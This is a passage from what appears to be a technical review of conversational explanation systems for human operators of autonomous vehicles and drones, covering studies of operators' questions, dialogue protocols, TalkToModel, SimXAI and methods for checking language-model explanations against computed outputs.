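- 23.3 per cent were about what the vehicle can do and how it works in general
- 18.5 per cent tested a guess about what had happened, such as "Did the rain affect your braking ability?"
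- 18.5 per cent challenged a decision
- 15.5 per cent asked about the vehicle's status or surroundings, such as the speed limit

Each main question led to three or four follow-ups on average. One participant asked why the vehicle had moved into the centre lane and learned that it was avoiding a car behind. The participant then asked whether that car had been too close, whether it had hit them, and whether the vehicle could have used the right lane instead. Some of these questions arose because the video showed only the view ahead and participants could not feel a collision, as a real passenger would. Remote operators cannot feel one either and often have only a few camera views, so they may need to ask the same questions in practice.

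Few of the questions could be answered by a single component. Answering whether the right lane was free, for example, requires combining what the vehicle's sensors detected with what its planner evaluated. Some were instructions phrased as questions, such as "Can you slow down?". The participants had no control over the vehicle, but an operator who types that expects it to slow down.

The second study tested whether answers helped. The researchers recruited 83 other people and split them into four groups. One group only watched the videos, all of which now showed crashes or near-crashes. A second also read a fixed text that described and justified what the vehicle had done. A third could question a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3 and had the expert notes. The fourth got both the text and the chatbot. Everyone took a quiz after each video, then a test of general knowledge about AI in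 vehicles and a questionnaire about workload.

| | Video only | Fixed text | Questions only | Text and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on the scenes | 56.74 | 65.07 | 58.33 | 65.07 |
| Median score on AI knowledge | 64 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| Questions asked | – | – | 346 | 366 |
| Share directly about the scene | – | – | 42% | 29% |

Both groups that read the text understood the scenes better than the other two groups. Being able to ask questions made no detectable difference, either on its own or in addition to the text. The researchers drew both the text and the quiz from the same expert notes, so the text contained many of the answers. But the chatbot had those notes too, and about 95 per cent of its answers about the scenes were correct. People could have got the same information by asking, and after the first quiz they knew what kind of facts would come up, but most of their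 questions were still about other things.

Those other questions were mostly about autonomous vehicles in general, and the chatbot answered them badly. Its answers were correct 60.6 per cent of the time for the group with questions only and 48.2 per cent for the group with both. The group with both still had the highest median score on the AI knowledge test, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the score is weak evidence that the conversations taught people anything.

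Molaei and colleagues found no difference in workload between the groups, all of which rated it low. The test statistics imply that the analysis covered 74 people, although 83 finished the study and the researchers had planned for 76 to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. The participants also had nothing else to do while they read or typed, so the result can't show how much the same chat would add to the workload of an operator watching several vehicles.

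The questions are also open to doubt because the videos came from a study of ordinary driving, with people at the wheel. The researchers presented the drivers' mistakes as the vehicle's own, so the chatbot told one user that it had got too close to the car in front because its attention was on communication. A real autonomous vehicle fails in other ways, and its failures would prompt different follow-up questions.

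### Questions that nobody asks

In the first driving study, participants had few, if any, questions about the uneventful videos. This is reasonable if nothing happened, but an operator who misses the early signs of a fault asks just as few, so the two cases look the same in a record of questions.

Replays can also reveal facts that operators need but don't ask about. Before the sessions, experts list the facts in each recording that should have affected a decision. Suppose they list eight for the climbing vehicle, and the operators together notice or ask about five. The analyst then tells the operators the other three and asks whether knowing them would have changed what they did. If so, the system has to provide those facts without being asked.

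Replays have their own biases. The archive contains only near-misses that someone noticed. Operators also know that the analyst chose each recording for a reason, so they will be more alert than they would be six hours into a quiet shift. They are therefore likely to ask more questions, and more relevant ones, than they would in real work.

In a Wizard of Oz study, operators learn what not to ask each time the wizard answers "I don't know". The analyst can limit this by collecting a round of questions before anyone answers, and by telling operators to ask what they would ask an experienced colleague. Any demonstration of the planned system should come at the end, because it would steer their questions towards what the system can already do.

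### Turning questions into requirements

Besides a list of operators' questions, developers need to know what information to store, when to show it and what the operator can do about it. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, list 17 questions that analysts can ask the future users of a system in which several drones work together. They developed these questions for DroneResponse, a system for emergencies such as river rescues, with help from firefighters in South Bend, Indiana.

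Four of the 17 questions are about explanation. The analyst asks in which situations operators would want a drone's behaviour explained and why, what information the explanation must include, and when and how it might lead them to override the drone. The last question is the most useful because it connects the explanation to what the operator might do. If no answer would ever lead the operator to intervene, the explanation can wait until after the mission.

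Each question is labeled with the parts of the design that its answer should fill in, such as a drone's role, a decision it makes by itself, the information behind that decision, or a permission. In one example, a drone tracking a person in a river runs low on battery, and the drones choose a replacement themselves. Three questions establish in turn that this decision is autonomous, that it requires the positions of all the drones, and that the human responders want to be able to override it. The requirements therefore include a command that assigns the tracking to a particular drone and stops the search for a replacement.

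Agrawal and colleagues also applied the questions to a building fire, but they answered the questions themselves, using earlier brainstorming sessions with the firefighters. They had not yet tried the questions in live interviews or built the resulting designs. Brainstorming has its own bias, because people in a meeting describe what they would like to have. For instance, the firefighters suggested that drones could mark hotspots on a roof with lasers. This is a good feature idea, but it doesn't show what a firefighter would ask when a drone leaves the roof without warning.

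Neither worked example turns the four questions about explanation into a requirement, but the steps would be the same. Suppose an operator watching a replay asks why the drones picked drone 2 as the replacement when drone 3 looked closer, and says she would have sent drone 3 if its battery was good enough. This could lead to a requirement that a tester can check part by part: *"When the drones choose a replacement, the system stores the position and battery level of every candidate and the reason for the choice. If the operator asks about the choice, the system shows these within five seconds, beside a control for assigning a different drone."*

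Storing the information behind a decision matters as much as displaying it. Agrawal and colleagues specify that an explanation should include the information the drone had at the time of the decision. A minute later the drones will have moved, and an answer based on their new positions could give a good reason for the choice that was not the actual reason.

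## Structuring the exchange of questions and answers

A system that has stored the data behind a decision can answer the first question about it. To answer the next one, it also needs a record of the conversation, because follow-up questions leave out whatever the earlier turns supplied. "What about the other one?" means nothing by itself. Researchers call this record the dialogue state. For an operator's questions, it needs at least five entries:

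- the subject, which is the object or event under discussion
- the contrast in force, which is the alternative the operator has in mind
- what the system has said
- what the operator seems to have accepted
- which questions are still open

### A record of six turns

In an invented example, an operator is watching two underwater vehicles, A and B. At 10:50 she asks why A has surfaced (turn 1). The system answers that A came up for a GPS fix because its position error had passed the 15-metre limit (turn 2). She asks, "What about the other one?" (turn 3). The system takes this to mean vehicle B and replies that B is still surveying because its error is only 6 metres (turn 4). She replies, "No, I meant the time before, at 10:10" (turn 5). The system answers that A surfaced at 10:10 because its plan required a fix before the survey (turn 6).

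| After turn | Subject | Contrast | Said by the system | Seems accepted | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surfacing at 10:50 | Continuing the survey (assumed) | – | – | Why did A surface? |
| 2 | A surfacing at 10:50 | Continuing the survey (assumed) | A's error passed 15 m | – | – |
| 3 | B staying down | Surfacing, as A did | As before | Reason for A at 10:50 (a guess) | Why hasn't B surfaced? |
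| 4 | B staying down | Surfacing, as A did | Adds: B's error is 6 m | As before | – |
| 5 | A surfacing at 10:10 | Starting the survey at once (assumed) | As before | As before | Why did A surface then? |
| 6 | A surfacing at 10:10 | Starting the survey at once (assumed) | Adds: the plan required a fix | As before | – |

At turn 3 the system has to reverse the contrast as well as put B's name into the earlier question, because B hasn't surfaced. At turn 5, the operator's "no" is a rejection of the system's reading of her question, but not of the fact that B's error is 6 metres, so that fact stays in the record. The system also has to look up the cause of the 10:10 surfacing, because the reason it gave for 10:50 would be wrong.

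The entry for what she has accepted is the least certain. She moved on after turn 2, which may mean she believed the answer or had no time to argue. It is safer to also record whether she said she agreed, acted on the answer, or only moved on. Each statement also needs a timestamp, because B's error will grow and "only 6 metres" will stop being true.

### A protocol drawn from real conversations

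The record shows where a conversation stands, and a protocol sets out what each party may do next. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derived one from transcripts of people explaining things. A dialogue starts with a question, or with an explanation that nobody asked for. It then moves between these states:

| State | What can happen next |
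|---|---|
| Question stated | The explainer explains, or asks a question back to clarify |
| Explanation presented | The questioner acknowledges it, asks a follow-up question or disputes it, or the dialogue ends |
| Explanation acknowledged | The questioner asks a follow-up question, or the dialogue ends |
| Argument presented | The explainer accepts the objection, counters it or explains further |
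| Argument accepted or countered | The argument ends, and the explanation resumes or ends with it |

A follow-up question leads to another explanation of the same topic, and a question about a new topic starts a new dialogue. One explanation can contain several arguments.

One example comes from Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. An assistant used an opponent's eye movements to predict his routes for the player. It said the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston because he kept looking at that path. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The assistant agreed, adding that the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and this ended both the argument and the explanation.

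The assistant had gaze data to support its agreement, but the protocol would have let it agree without any. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) treats arguments as evidence that supports explanations, which suggests a stricter rule for answering operators. When an operator disputes a reason, the system should show the data it is based on and concede only if that data supports the objection.

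Madumal and colleagues built the protocol from 398 explanation dialogues, labelling each piece of text by what it did and grouping the labels. The largest share, 145 dialogues, came from supreme court transcripts. The rest came from interviews by journalists, public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and chatbot conversations. The dialogues came from only 20 transcripts, so many share the same speakers and setting. None involved a person supervising a machine. People often argued with each other, except on Reddit, but they hardly ever argued with chatbots, so a protocol based on chatbot logs alone would probably have left argument out.

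The researchers then tested the protocol with 14 participants playing Ticket to Ride, who produced 101 dialogues. Software made the predictions, and a hidden person put them into words. Ninety-six dialogues followed the protocol. In the other five, players overlapped steps that the protocol puts in sequence, for example by starting an argument before their follow-up question was answered. Operators in a hurry are likely to do the same.

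This close fit shows that the protocol's moves cover most of what these players typed. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the hidden person followed the protocol and ended any dialogue in which a player broke it, so only the players' moves could have failed to fit. A close fit also doesn't show that the protocol guides a dialogue well, since a protocol that allowed any move at any time would have fitted all 101 dialogues without providing any guidance. The test didn't measure whether players understood the predictions or played better.

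### A dialogue game for classifiers

Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, worked the other way round, designing the moves from theory and then checking whether people used them. Their dialogue game covers classifiers that follow readable rules. In one example, the system claims that a beer is a Blanche. The user can ask:

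- why (its colour is pale and its bitterness is low)
- why it isn't another style (it would be a Porter if its colour were brown)
- what a term such as "bitterness" means
- what range of numbers counts as "high"
- for an alternative explanation (it would also be a Porter if its colour were brown and its strength were in the lowest band)

The game keeps a more formal version of the vehicle example's record. One list holds every explanation the system has given. Another holds only those that still stand, so when the user requests an alternative, the system removes the earlier explanation from that list. Other lists hold the terms and beer styles the user can still ask about. Madumal and colleagues' protocol has no such record of each party's commitments, because they couldn't observe commitments in their transcripts.

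Stepin and colleagues collected 60 dialogues about beers, basketball players and thyroid patients, with some people taking part in more than one. In 57 of them, users asked for explanations, making 331 requests in all. Users wanted an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactual explanations they received. Stepin and colleagues conclude that the explanation a system ranks highest may not be the one a user finds most satisfying. This is reasonable, but some users may just have been trying out the options. One said the alternative contained nothing new.

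Almost all users accepted the system's claim in the end. The researchers had chosen three cases that the classifier got right, so the results can't show whether users would also have accepted a wrong claim. The results also can't show how well the protocol fits, since users could only make the moves it allowed.

In their comments, users described problems that those limits caused. One user found the preset options unclear and wanted to go back to the original prediction after a counterfactual explanation, which the game didn't allow. Another asked about bitterness after discussing India pale ale, wanting to know what counted as low bitterness for the Blanche. The system gave the range for high bitterness because its current subject was still the pale ale. The game also has no move that lets the system ask the user a question, and Stepin and colleagues recommend adding one.

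### Telling whether the operator has understood

Most of the dialogues that Madumal and colleagues studied ended with an explanation and no final sign that the listener had understood. *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) holds that an explanation succeeds only if it transfers understanding to the person who asked. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) describes a dialogue with an opening, an explanation stage and a closing stage, in which the parties test that transfer by switching to an examination, a separate kind of dialogue. Madumal and colleagues' protocol has no examination and relies on the listener's acknowledgement.

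An acknowledgement is weak evidence that an operator has understood an explanation, since she may type "OK" just to clear the screen when she is busy. An examination could be a single question, such as what she expects vehicle A to do next. She has probably understood why it surfaced if she says it will dive again after the GPS fix, but not if she expects it to wait for a recovery boat. Asking this after every answer would take time she may not have, so it is better suited to training or to a pause before a command she can't undo. At other times, the system can monitor her actions. If she sends the boat after being told about the GPS fix, she has either misunderstood or has information the system lacks.

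### Interpreting follow-up questions with a language model

Older explanation chatbots pass each message through separate parts that classify the question, manage the dialogue and fill in a template. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, replace those parts with one language model and leave the software that computes the explanations unchanged. Their layer, SimXAI, chooses from 11 functions, including ones that return a prediction, explain why another outcome didn't occur, or show what happens if an input changes.

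For each message, the language model decides whether it needs a function and which one, then fills in the required details, such as a patient number. If a detail is missing, the model searches the earlier conversation, and if that fails, it asks the user. It then runs the function and puts the result into words. If it decides it needs no function, it answers from its general knowledge. That may be acceptable for "What does position error mean?", but the model should never answer a question about a particular vehicle that way.

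Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the layer parses, or interprets, messages. SimXAI chose the right function for 86 per cent of 462 single-turn messages, which can be understood on their own ("What does the model predict for patient 81?"), and 88 per cent of 26 multi-turn messages, which depend on earlier ones ("And how could that change?"). It scored 92.5 and 96 per cent on two sets of longer conversations written by another language model.

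Nguyen and colleagues suggest that context helps the model identify what users want, but the comparison is weak because the sets differ in content and size. With only 26 messages, a score of 88 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 71 to 96 per cent. The scores also measure only whether the system chose the right function, so a system that correctly chose "explain why" but applied it to vehicle B instead of A would still get the point. In a separate check of answers to questions that relied on earlier turns, 91 per cent used the context properly in one set and 95 per cent in the other.

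The user study gives better evidence. Thirty people without special expertise used two versions of TalkToModel, an earlier chat system, to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. One version kept the original conversational parts and the other used SimXAI instead. Both computed the same explanations, so any difference came from the conversation.

| | Original | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
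| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages per session | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes per session | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Rating for keeping track of context (1–5) | 3.13 | 4.37 |

Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI. The gain is large, and each person used both versions in random order, so differences between people can't explain it. But the questions were about facts the system could look up, such as a patient's glucose value or the most important feature for a prediction. They tested whether people could get information out of the system, which is easier than understanding the model or deciding whether to trust it. The study also doesn't separate better handling of follow-up questions from better handling of ordinary ones.

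The language model can misreport what the function returned, a risk that templates mostly avoid. In a further test, between 6 and 9 per cent of SimXAI's answers contained such errors. An operator could therefore read a wrong depth in a well-written sentence.

### Repairing misunderstandings

No system will interpret every question correctly, so it needs ways to notice and correct mistakes. Conversation researchers call this repair.

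Misreadings do the most harm when they produce a confident answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a user asks TalkToModel what it would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" The system applies 105 to the patient's body mass index, keeps glucose at 50 and changes its prediction from no diabetes to diabetes. SimXAI takes "it" to mean glucose, and the prediction remains no diabetes.

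TalkToModel's answer names both values, so an attentive user could spot the mistake. Naming the subject in every answer is the easiest form of repair. At turn 4 of the vehicle example, "B is still surveying" showed the operator that the system had misread her, whereas "It is still surveying" might have left her believing something false about A.

When an operator's question is ambiguous, the system can ask, "Do you mean vehicle B, or A's earlier surfacing?" If both answers are short, it can save a turn by giving both, each clearly labelled. If the most likely reading is correct with probability *p*, a wrong answer wastes *w* seconds and a clarifying question takes *q* seconds, asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*w* > *q*. For example, if *w* is 20 and *q* is 5, the system should ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. If the operator might act on the wrong answer and lose the vehicle, *w* is far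 larger, and the system should ask even when *p* is close to 1.

Sometimes the system has to admit that it can't answer. The hidden person in the Ticket to Ride test had a fixed reply for this, "I'm unable to answer that," which didn't indicate whether the question was unclear or the data was missing. An operator needs to know which, because she can reword an unclear question but has to look elsewhere for missing data. XAgent, another of the older systems that Nguyen and colleagues examined, was more helpful. When it couldn't interpret a bare "Why?", it reported this and listed questions the user might have meant. But it had just told the user that he would not get a loan, so it should have been able to work out what "Why?" referred to.

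### Steering without typing

Many misunderstandings come from typed references, and a click can avoid them. If the operator clicks vehicle B and then "Why?", the subject of the question is unambiguous. Moore and Swartout's pointing interface let users select parts of an explanation in the same way. A single click doesn't supply the contrast, but the operator could select B, then A, and ask why they are behaving differently.

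Suggested questions save typing and show what the system can answer. Which suggestions are useful depends on the record, so after turn 2 they might include "When will A dive again?" and "Why is B still down?" Suggestions also direct attention towards questions the designers expected, so the operator still needs a way to ask something else. Labels need care too. One of Stepin and colleagues' users had trouble telling a request for "details" from a request for "clarification".

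People also want to adjust how much an answer tells them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 participants, mostly academics in science and engineering, a slider beside each chatbot answer that set the complexity of its language to one of five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Participants explored subjects they knew little about, both with the slider and with an ordinary chat window. Thirteen valued the flexibility. Seven typed requests for simpler or more complex answers, and four of those seven hadn't yet seen the slider, so it couldn't have prompted their requests.

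Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. When Panigrahi and August had language models write five versions of answers to 98 scientific questions, the texts usually got longer from level to level, but the share of unfamiliar words and the amount of information often fell when they should have risen. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at increasing all three at every step, but it did so for only 17 per cent of questions. Labels that were further apart, from "child" to "expert", raised the best result to 34 per cent. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

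A slider for operators can avoid the problem by controlling the amount of detail instead of the language. The lowest level could show "GPS fix", the next could add the position error and its limit, and the highest could add the sensor readings. Each level then contains everything in the one below, and the levels don't depend on a language model's estimate of complexity.

### Fixed protocols and free conversation

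A fixed protocol works best when designers know the questions in advance and the operator has little time. Buttons for "Why?", "What next?" and "What if I stop it?" give the same kind of answer every time, so the operator can learn where to look. Testers can also check such a system more thoroughly. Stepin and colleagues wrote their dialogue game as a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted dialogue, which testers can use to produce test conversations automatically.

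Free conversation is better than buttons for unexpected faults and for reviewing a mission afterwards, when the operator has time and may not know what she is looking for. It lets her return to an earlier point, object to an answer or ask about something the buttons don't cover, but nobody can test every possible conversation beforehand.

A design can also let operators word their questions freely while fixed software produces the answers. A language model interprets what the operator types, and templates report the numbers, so the model can't misreport them. Commands need a fixed confirmation step. If the operator types "Can you keep it at 20 metres?", the system should show which vehicle it will hold and at what depth, then wait for her to confirm.

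## Answering questions about a model's prediction

Once a system has worked out what an operator is asking, it still must find a true answer. If she asks why a machine learning model raised an alarm, the system has to run a computation on that model.

### One alert and four kinds of question

In an invented example, a model watches the underwater vehicle's motor for signs of a fault. Input *a* is 1 if the motor is above its temperature limit and 0 if it isn't. Input *b* is 1 if the motor's current is unsteady and 0 if it is steady. The model computes:

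log-odds = −2 + 3*a* + *b*

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*L*), so log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5. The system shows an alert when the probability is above 0.5. Both inputs are now 1, which gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

The operator asks, "Why the motor alert?" The system answers in five steps:

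1. It interprets the question as a request for the reasons behind this alert.
2. It turns the question into an executable query, which names the computation (attribution), the case (this alert) and the comparison (*a* = *b* = 0).
3. It runs the computation, which gives a contribution of 3 for the temperature and 1 for the current.
4. It states the result with its limits: "Compared with a cool motor and a steady current, the high temperature added 3 to the fault score and the unsteady current added 1. This doesn't show what is heating the motor."
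5. It stores the readings, the model version, the query and the output, and puts a link to them beside the answer.

Other questions about the same alert need other computations:

| Question | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the alert come up? | Feature attribution | The temperature contributed 3 and the current 1 |
| What would clear it? | Counterfactual | A motor temperature within the limit |
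| What if the current steadies? | What-if | The probability falls to 0.73 and the alert stays on |
| Does an unsteady current usually set it off? | Global trend | No, an unsteady current never triggers the alert without a hot motor |

With two inputs, the system can find the global trend by trying all four combinations. For a larger model, it would need a sample of past cases.

The operator might follow up her first question with "What would clear it?" and then "And if only the current steadies?" The three answers come from separate computations, but they have to agree. The contributions of 3 and 1 add up to 4, as they should, since the log-odds rise from −2 to 2. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the log-odds by 3, which matches the temperature's contribution. The resulting probability of 0.27 is below the threshold, so the counterfactual holds. Setting *b* to 0 lowers the log-odds by only 1.

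The computations agree only if they use the same readings, model version, threshold and comparison case. A what-if tool with an old threshold of 0.8 would report that steadying the current clears the alert. To see the effect of the comparison case, suppose the motor is hot on 10 per cent of dives and the current is unsteady on half of them. Compared with an average dive, the hot motor contributes 2.7 instead of 3, and the unsteady current contributes 0.5 instead of 1. Both pairs of figures are correct, but an operator who sees one after the other will think the system has contradicted itself.

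Correct answers can also differ because the model combines its inputs. If the log-odds were −2 + 4*ab*, the model would raise an alert only when the motor was hot and the current was also unsteady. A method that shares the credit equally would credit each input with 2, although removing either one lowers the log-odds by 4. The system should explain this difference to the operator.

All four answers describe how the model behaves, and the motor may behave differently. Slowing the motor might bring its temperature within the limit and clear the alert while a worn bearing continues to wear.

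### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that joined these steps in one conversation. TalkToModel was designed for models that classify rows of a table, such as records of patients or loan applicants.

The system's queries follow a grammar, a set of rules for combining two dozen operations. The operations include selecting a group of cases, changing a feature, making predictions, computing attributions, finding counterfactuals and summarising the model's mistakes. The system adds each new dataset's feature names and values to the grammar. In one conversation, a user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The system selects those patients, makes the predictions, changes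 the index and predicts again. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent. When the user later asks about "these people", another operation retrieves the last selection from the conversation.

A language model called T5 translates questions into queries. To train it, Slack and colleagues wrote sample questions with gaps, and the software filled the gaps from the dataset to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries. As T5 writes a query, the software blocks any word that would break the query grammar. Every query can therefore run, but it may still be wrong. For example, T5 could turn a question about the motor's current into a valid query about its temperature.

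The researchers tested the translation by asking crowd workers to reword questions about three datasets. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right query for 63.5 per cent of questions on credit, 66.4 per cent on reoffending and 76.8 per cent on diabetes. When the question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training data, the figures fell to 44.6, 24.1 and 51.2 per cent. Exact matching is strict, since two different queries can give the same answer. But the system did worst on unusual combinations, which operators are likely to ask for when dealing with an unforeseen fault.

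#### Choosing among explanations

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so TalkToModel runs several and picks one. The candidates are four settings of LIME and one version of SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. The system adds random noise to the features that each method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. For a set of features *m*, the score is

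Fudge(*m*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + noise on *m*)|

where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for case *x*. The system adds up the scores for the top feature, the top two and so on, up to half of all the features. It chooses the explanation with the highest total, and if two are within 0.01 of each other, it prefers the one whose ranking is more stable.

In the motor example, if both inputs were continuous readings, a method that ranked temperature first would score about three times as high as one that ranked current first, so the test detects a bad ranking. But it ignores the sign of each contribution, so an explanation in which the hot motor *lowered* the fault score would do just as well. Because the noise is small, the test is also a poor guide to what happens when a reading changes a lot.

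The system then fills in a sentence template for each operation, usually within two seconds of the question.

#### The user study

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offered similar functions. Forty-five health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. They used the chat for five and the dashboard for the other five, in random order. Participants could answer every question with either tool, but they could also reply that they couldn't determine the answer.

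| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, chat | Machine learning group, dashboard | Machine learning group, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row multiplies the two above it. The median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat and 159 with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 82 per cent found the chat easier and 73 per cent would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54 per cent of the machine learning group would be more likely to use it, although every answer the group completed with it was correct. One of them wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself." A link to the readings and the query would help such users.

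Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, the workers had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. Much of the chat's advantage therefore came from making information easier to find. As with SimXAI, this doesn't show that people understood the model better.

Slack and colleagues also report that the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. This count probably leaves out messages that the system misread but still answered, such as one in a test by Nguyen and colleagues in which it mistook a glucose value for a body mass index.

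These results are out of date because newer language models interpret questions much better than T5, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they replaced TalkToModel's parser with one. But systems still use a language model to interpret the question and ordinary software to compute the answer.

### From a grammar to tools

*InterroLang* (2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that classify text, such as a detector of hate speech. It can show which words contributed most to a label, rewrite the text to change the label, or retrieve similar examples from the training data. If a question has two likely readings or lacks a detail, it prompts the user to clarify. On questions people typed during its user study, a small language model with extra trained layers identified the right operation 79 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

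InterroLang also offers free-text rationales, in which a language model gives reasons for the classifier's label. The language model does not analyse the classifier, so a rationale may be plausible without reflecting how the classifier chose the label. In a small test, six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper, tried to guess the classifier's label after reading explanations. They guessed correctly in 95 per cent of cases that included a rationale, 91 per cent with word-level attributions and 85 per cent with counterfactuals. The higher score for rationales may not mean that they explain the classifier better. The language model can know the label when it writes a rationale, and its wording may give the label away, so a reader can guess correctly without learning why the classifier chose it.

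The paper concludes that people predict a model's output better after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Participants looked at about four explanations on average before guessing, but no comparison group had to guess after only one.

Later designs, including SimXAI, replace the grammar with a list of functions that a language model can call. The system in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) has twenty functions, including attribution, counterfactuals, what-if analysis and retrieval of a patient's record. Each has a description of when to use it and what details it needs. To add a function, a developer writes a description instead of generating training data and retraining a parser.

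The system can still choose the wrong function. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a system in which GPT-5.1 chooses among 12 functions. They checked 100 of the 1,251 questions people had asked it and found that it had chosen an appropriate function for 83. If someone asks what would clear an alert and the system gives an attribution instead, the answer is true but doesn't address the question. It helps if the system names the computation in its reply, for example "I compared this alert with normal readings."

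### Answers with no computation behind them

A language model can reply to some questions, such as what a heatmap is, from general knowledge without using a tool, but that knowledge is unreliable even about explanation methods.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the Singapore experiment on follow-up questions with AI systems in place of the human experts. Twenty participants chatted with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text. Another twenty chatted with EMCEE, a version trained further on conversations it generated itself. Both systems had a description of the on-screen explanation, but neither could run the image classifier or the explanation method. A third group of twenty read the explanations on their own.

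The 40 conversations contained 358 questions. Of these, 87 were about general concepts ("What is a deep learning model?"), 168 were about the explanation provided, and 103 went beyond it. One participant asked how the classifier would label an animal if its distinctive parts were hidden. A reliable answer requires running the classifier on an altered image, which these systems could not do.

Three annotators rated a sample of 60 answers, ten for each system and type of question:

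| Rated factually correct | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|
| General concepts | 70% | 83% |
| The explanation provided | 77% | 87% |
| Questions that went beyond it | 70% | 80% |

On these ratings, about 28 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 17 per cent of EMCEE's were untrue. Each cell has only ten answers, so the differences between question types mean little, but the overall error rate is too high for a control room.

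The paper's examples of untrue answers come from EMCEE's generated training conversations, not from the chats with participants. One is that Grad-CAM, the heatmap method, has no limitations. Another is that LIME produces classifications, when it scores the regions of an image. The researchers trained a detector to remove such answers before training EMCEE. It correctly classified 79.5 per cent of held-out test sentences, so some false answers presumably remained in the training data.

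Participants' success at picking the most accurate classifier still rose by 21 percentage points on average after they talked to EMCEE, compared with 8 for LLaVA-1.5 and 2 for reading alone. Their trust in the explanations also rose, although they could not easily tell which answers were false. For questions about concepts, a safer design returns text that an expert has checked. TalkToModel had an operation for this that looked up a term's definition.

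### Checking each sentence against the output

A system can run the right function and get the right numbers but still misreport them when a language model turns them into prose, because the model has also learned which things usually occur together. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the direction of a contribution that seems counterintuitive, or alter a value to fit expectations. For example, if a cold motor had raised the fault score, a language model might write that a hot one did. Such errors are most likely when a result is surprising, which is also when an operator most needs the explanation.

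*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to catch such errors. A second language model reads the finished explanation and extracts what it claims about each feature. Ordinary software then compares the claims with the table of SHAP contributions. It can check three things:

- **value:** whether the explanation gives the right reading for the feature
- **sign:** whether it has the feature pushing the prediction in the right direction
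- **rank:** whether it puts the features in the right order of importance

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same comparison to correct the text. The software lists each mismatch, and another component looks up the right entry and gives instructions for correcting it.

These checks can miss a feature that the explanation leaves out. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinicians, therefore measures how much of the total contribution the written explanation covers, and reports 94 per cent on average. An explanation of the motor alert that mentioned only the temperature would cover 75 per cent.

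Suppose a language model writes this about the alert: "The hot motor raised the fault probability by 3 percentage points because its cooling has failed. Steadying the current would clear the alert." A checker has to split the text into separate claims:

| Claim | Tool's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The hot motor raised the probability | Contribution of +3 | True |
| The rise was 3 percentage points | +3 is in log-odds | False |
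| The cooling has failed | The model has no data on cooling | Unsupported |
| Steadying the current would clear the alert | Probability of 0.73, threshold of 0.5 | False |

A check of only sign and rank would pass this text, even though its unit is wrong. The error is large, since the hot motor raised the probability by 61 percentage points. Checking the last claim requires the what-if result, so the checker must have the output of every function relevant to the answer and run any that are missing.

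The claim about cooling is harder to deal with because no output can confirm or refute it. *How good is my story?* explores scoring such assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. But the claim may be predictable just because failed cooling is a common reason for a hot motor, which doesn't show that the cooling failed in this one. For operators, the system should delete the claim or label it as a guess.

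The checker can also make mistakes, because a language model does the extraction. Using templates for numbers, units and thresholds avoids this problem and leaves less to check. Even if the words match the table perfectly, the table may not be faithful to the model. Checking that requires a separate test, such as perturbing the inputs.

### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

An operator can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. If she is told that the unsteady current contributed to the alert, she may conclude that steadying it will clear the alert, but the attribution doesn't show that.

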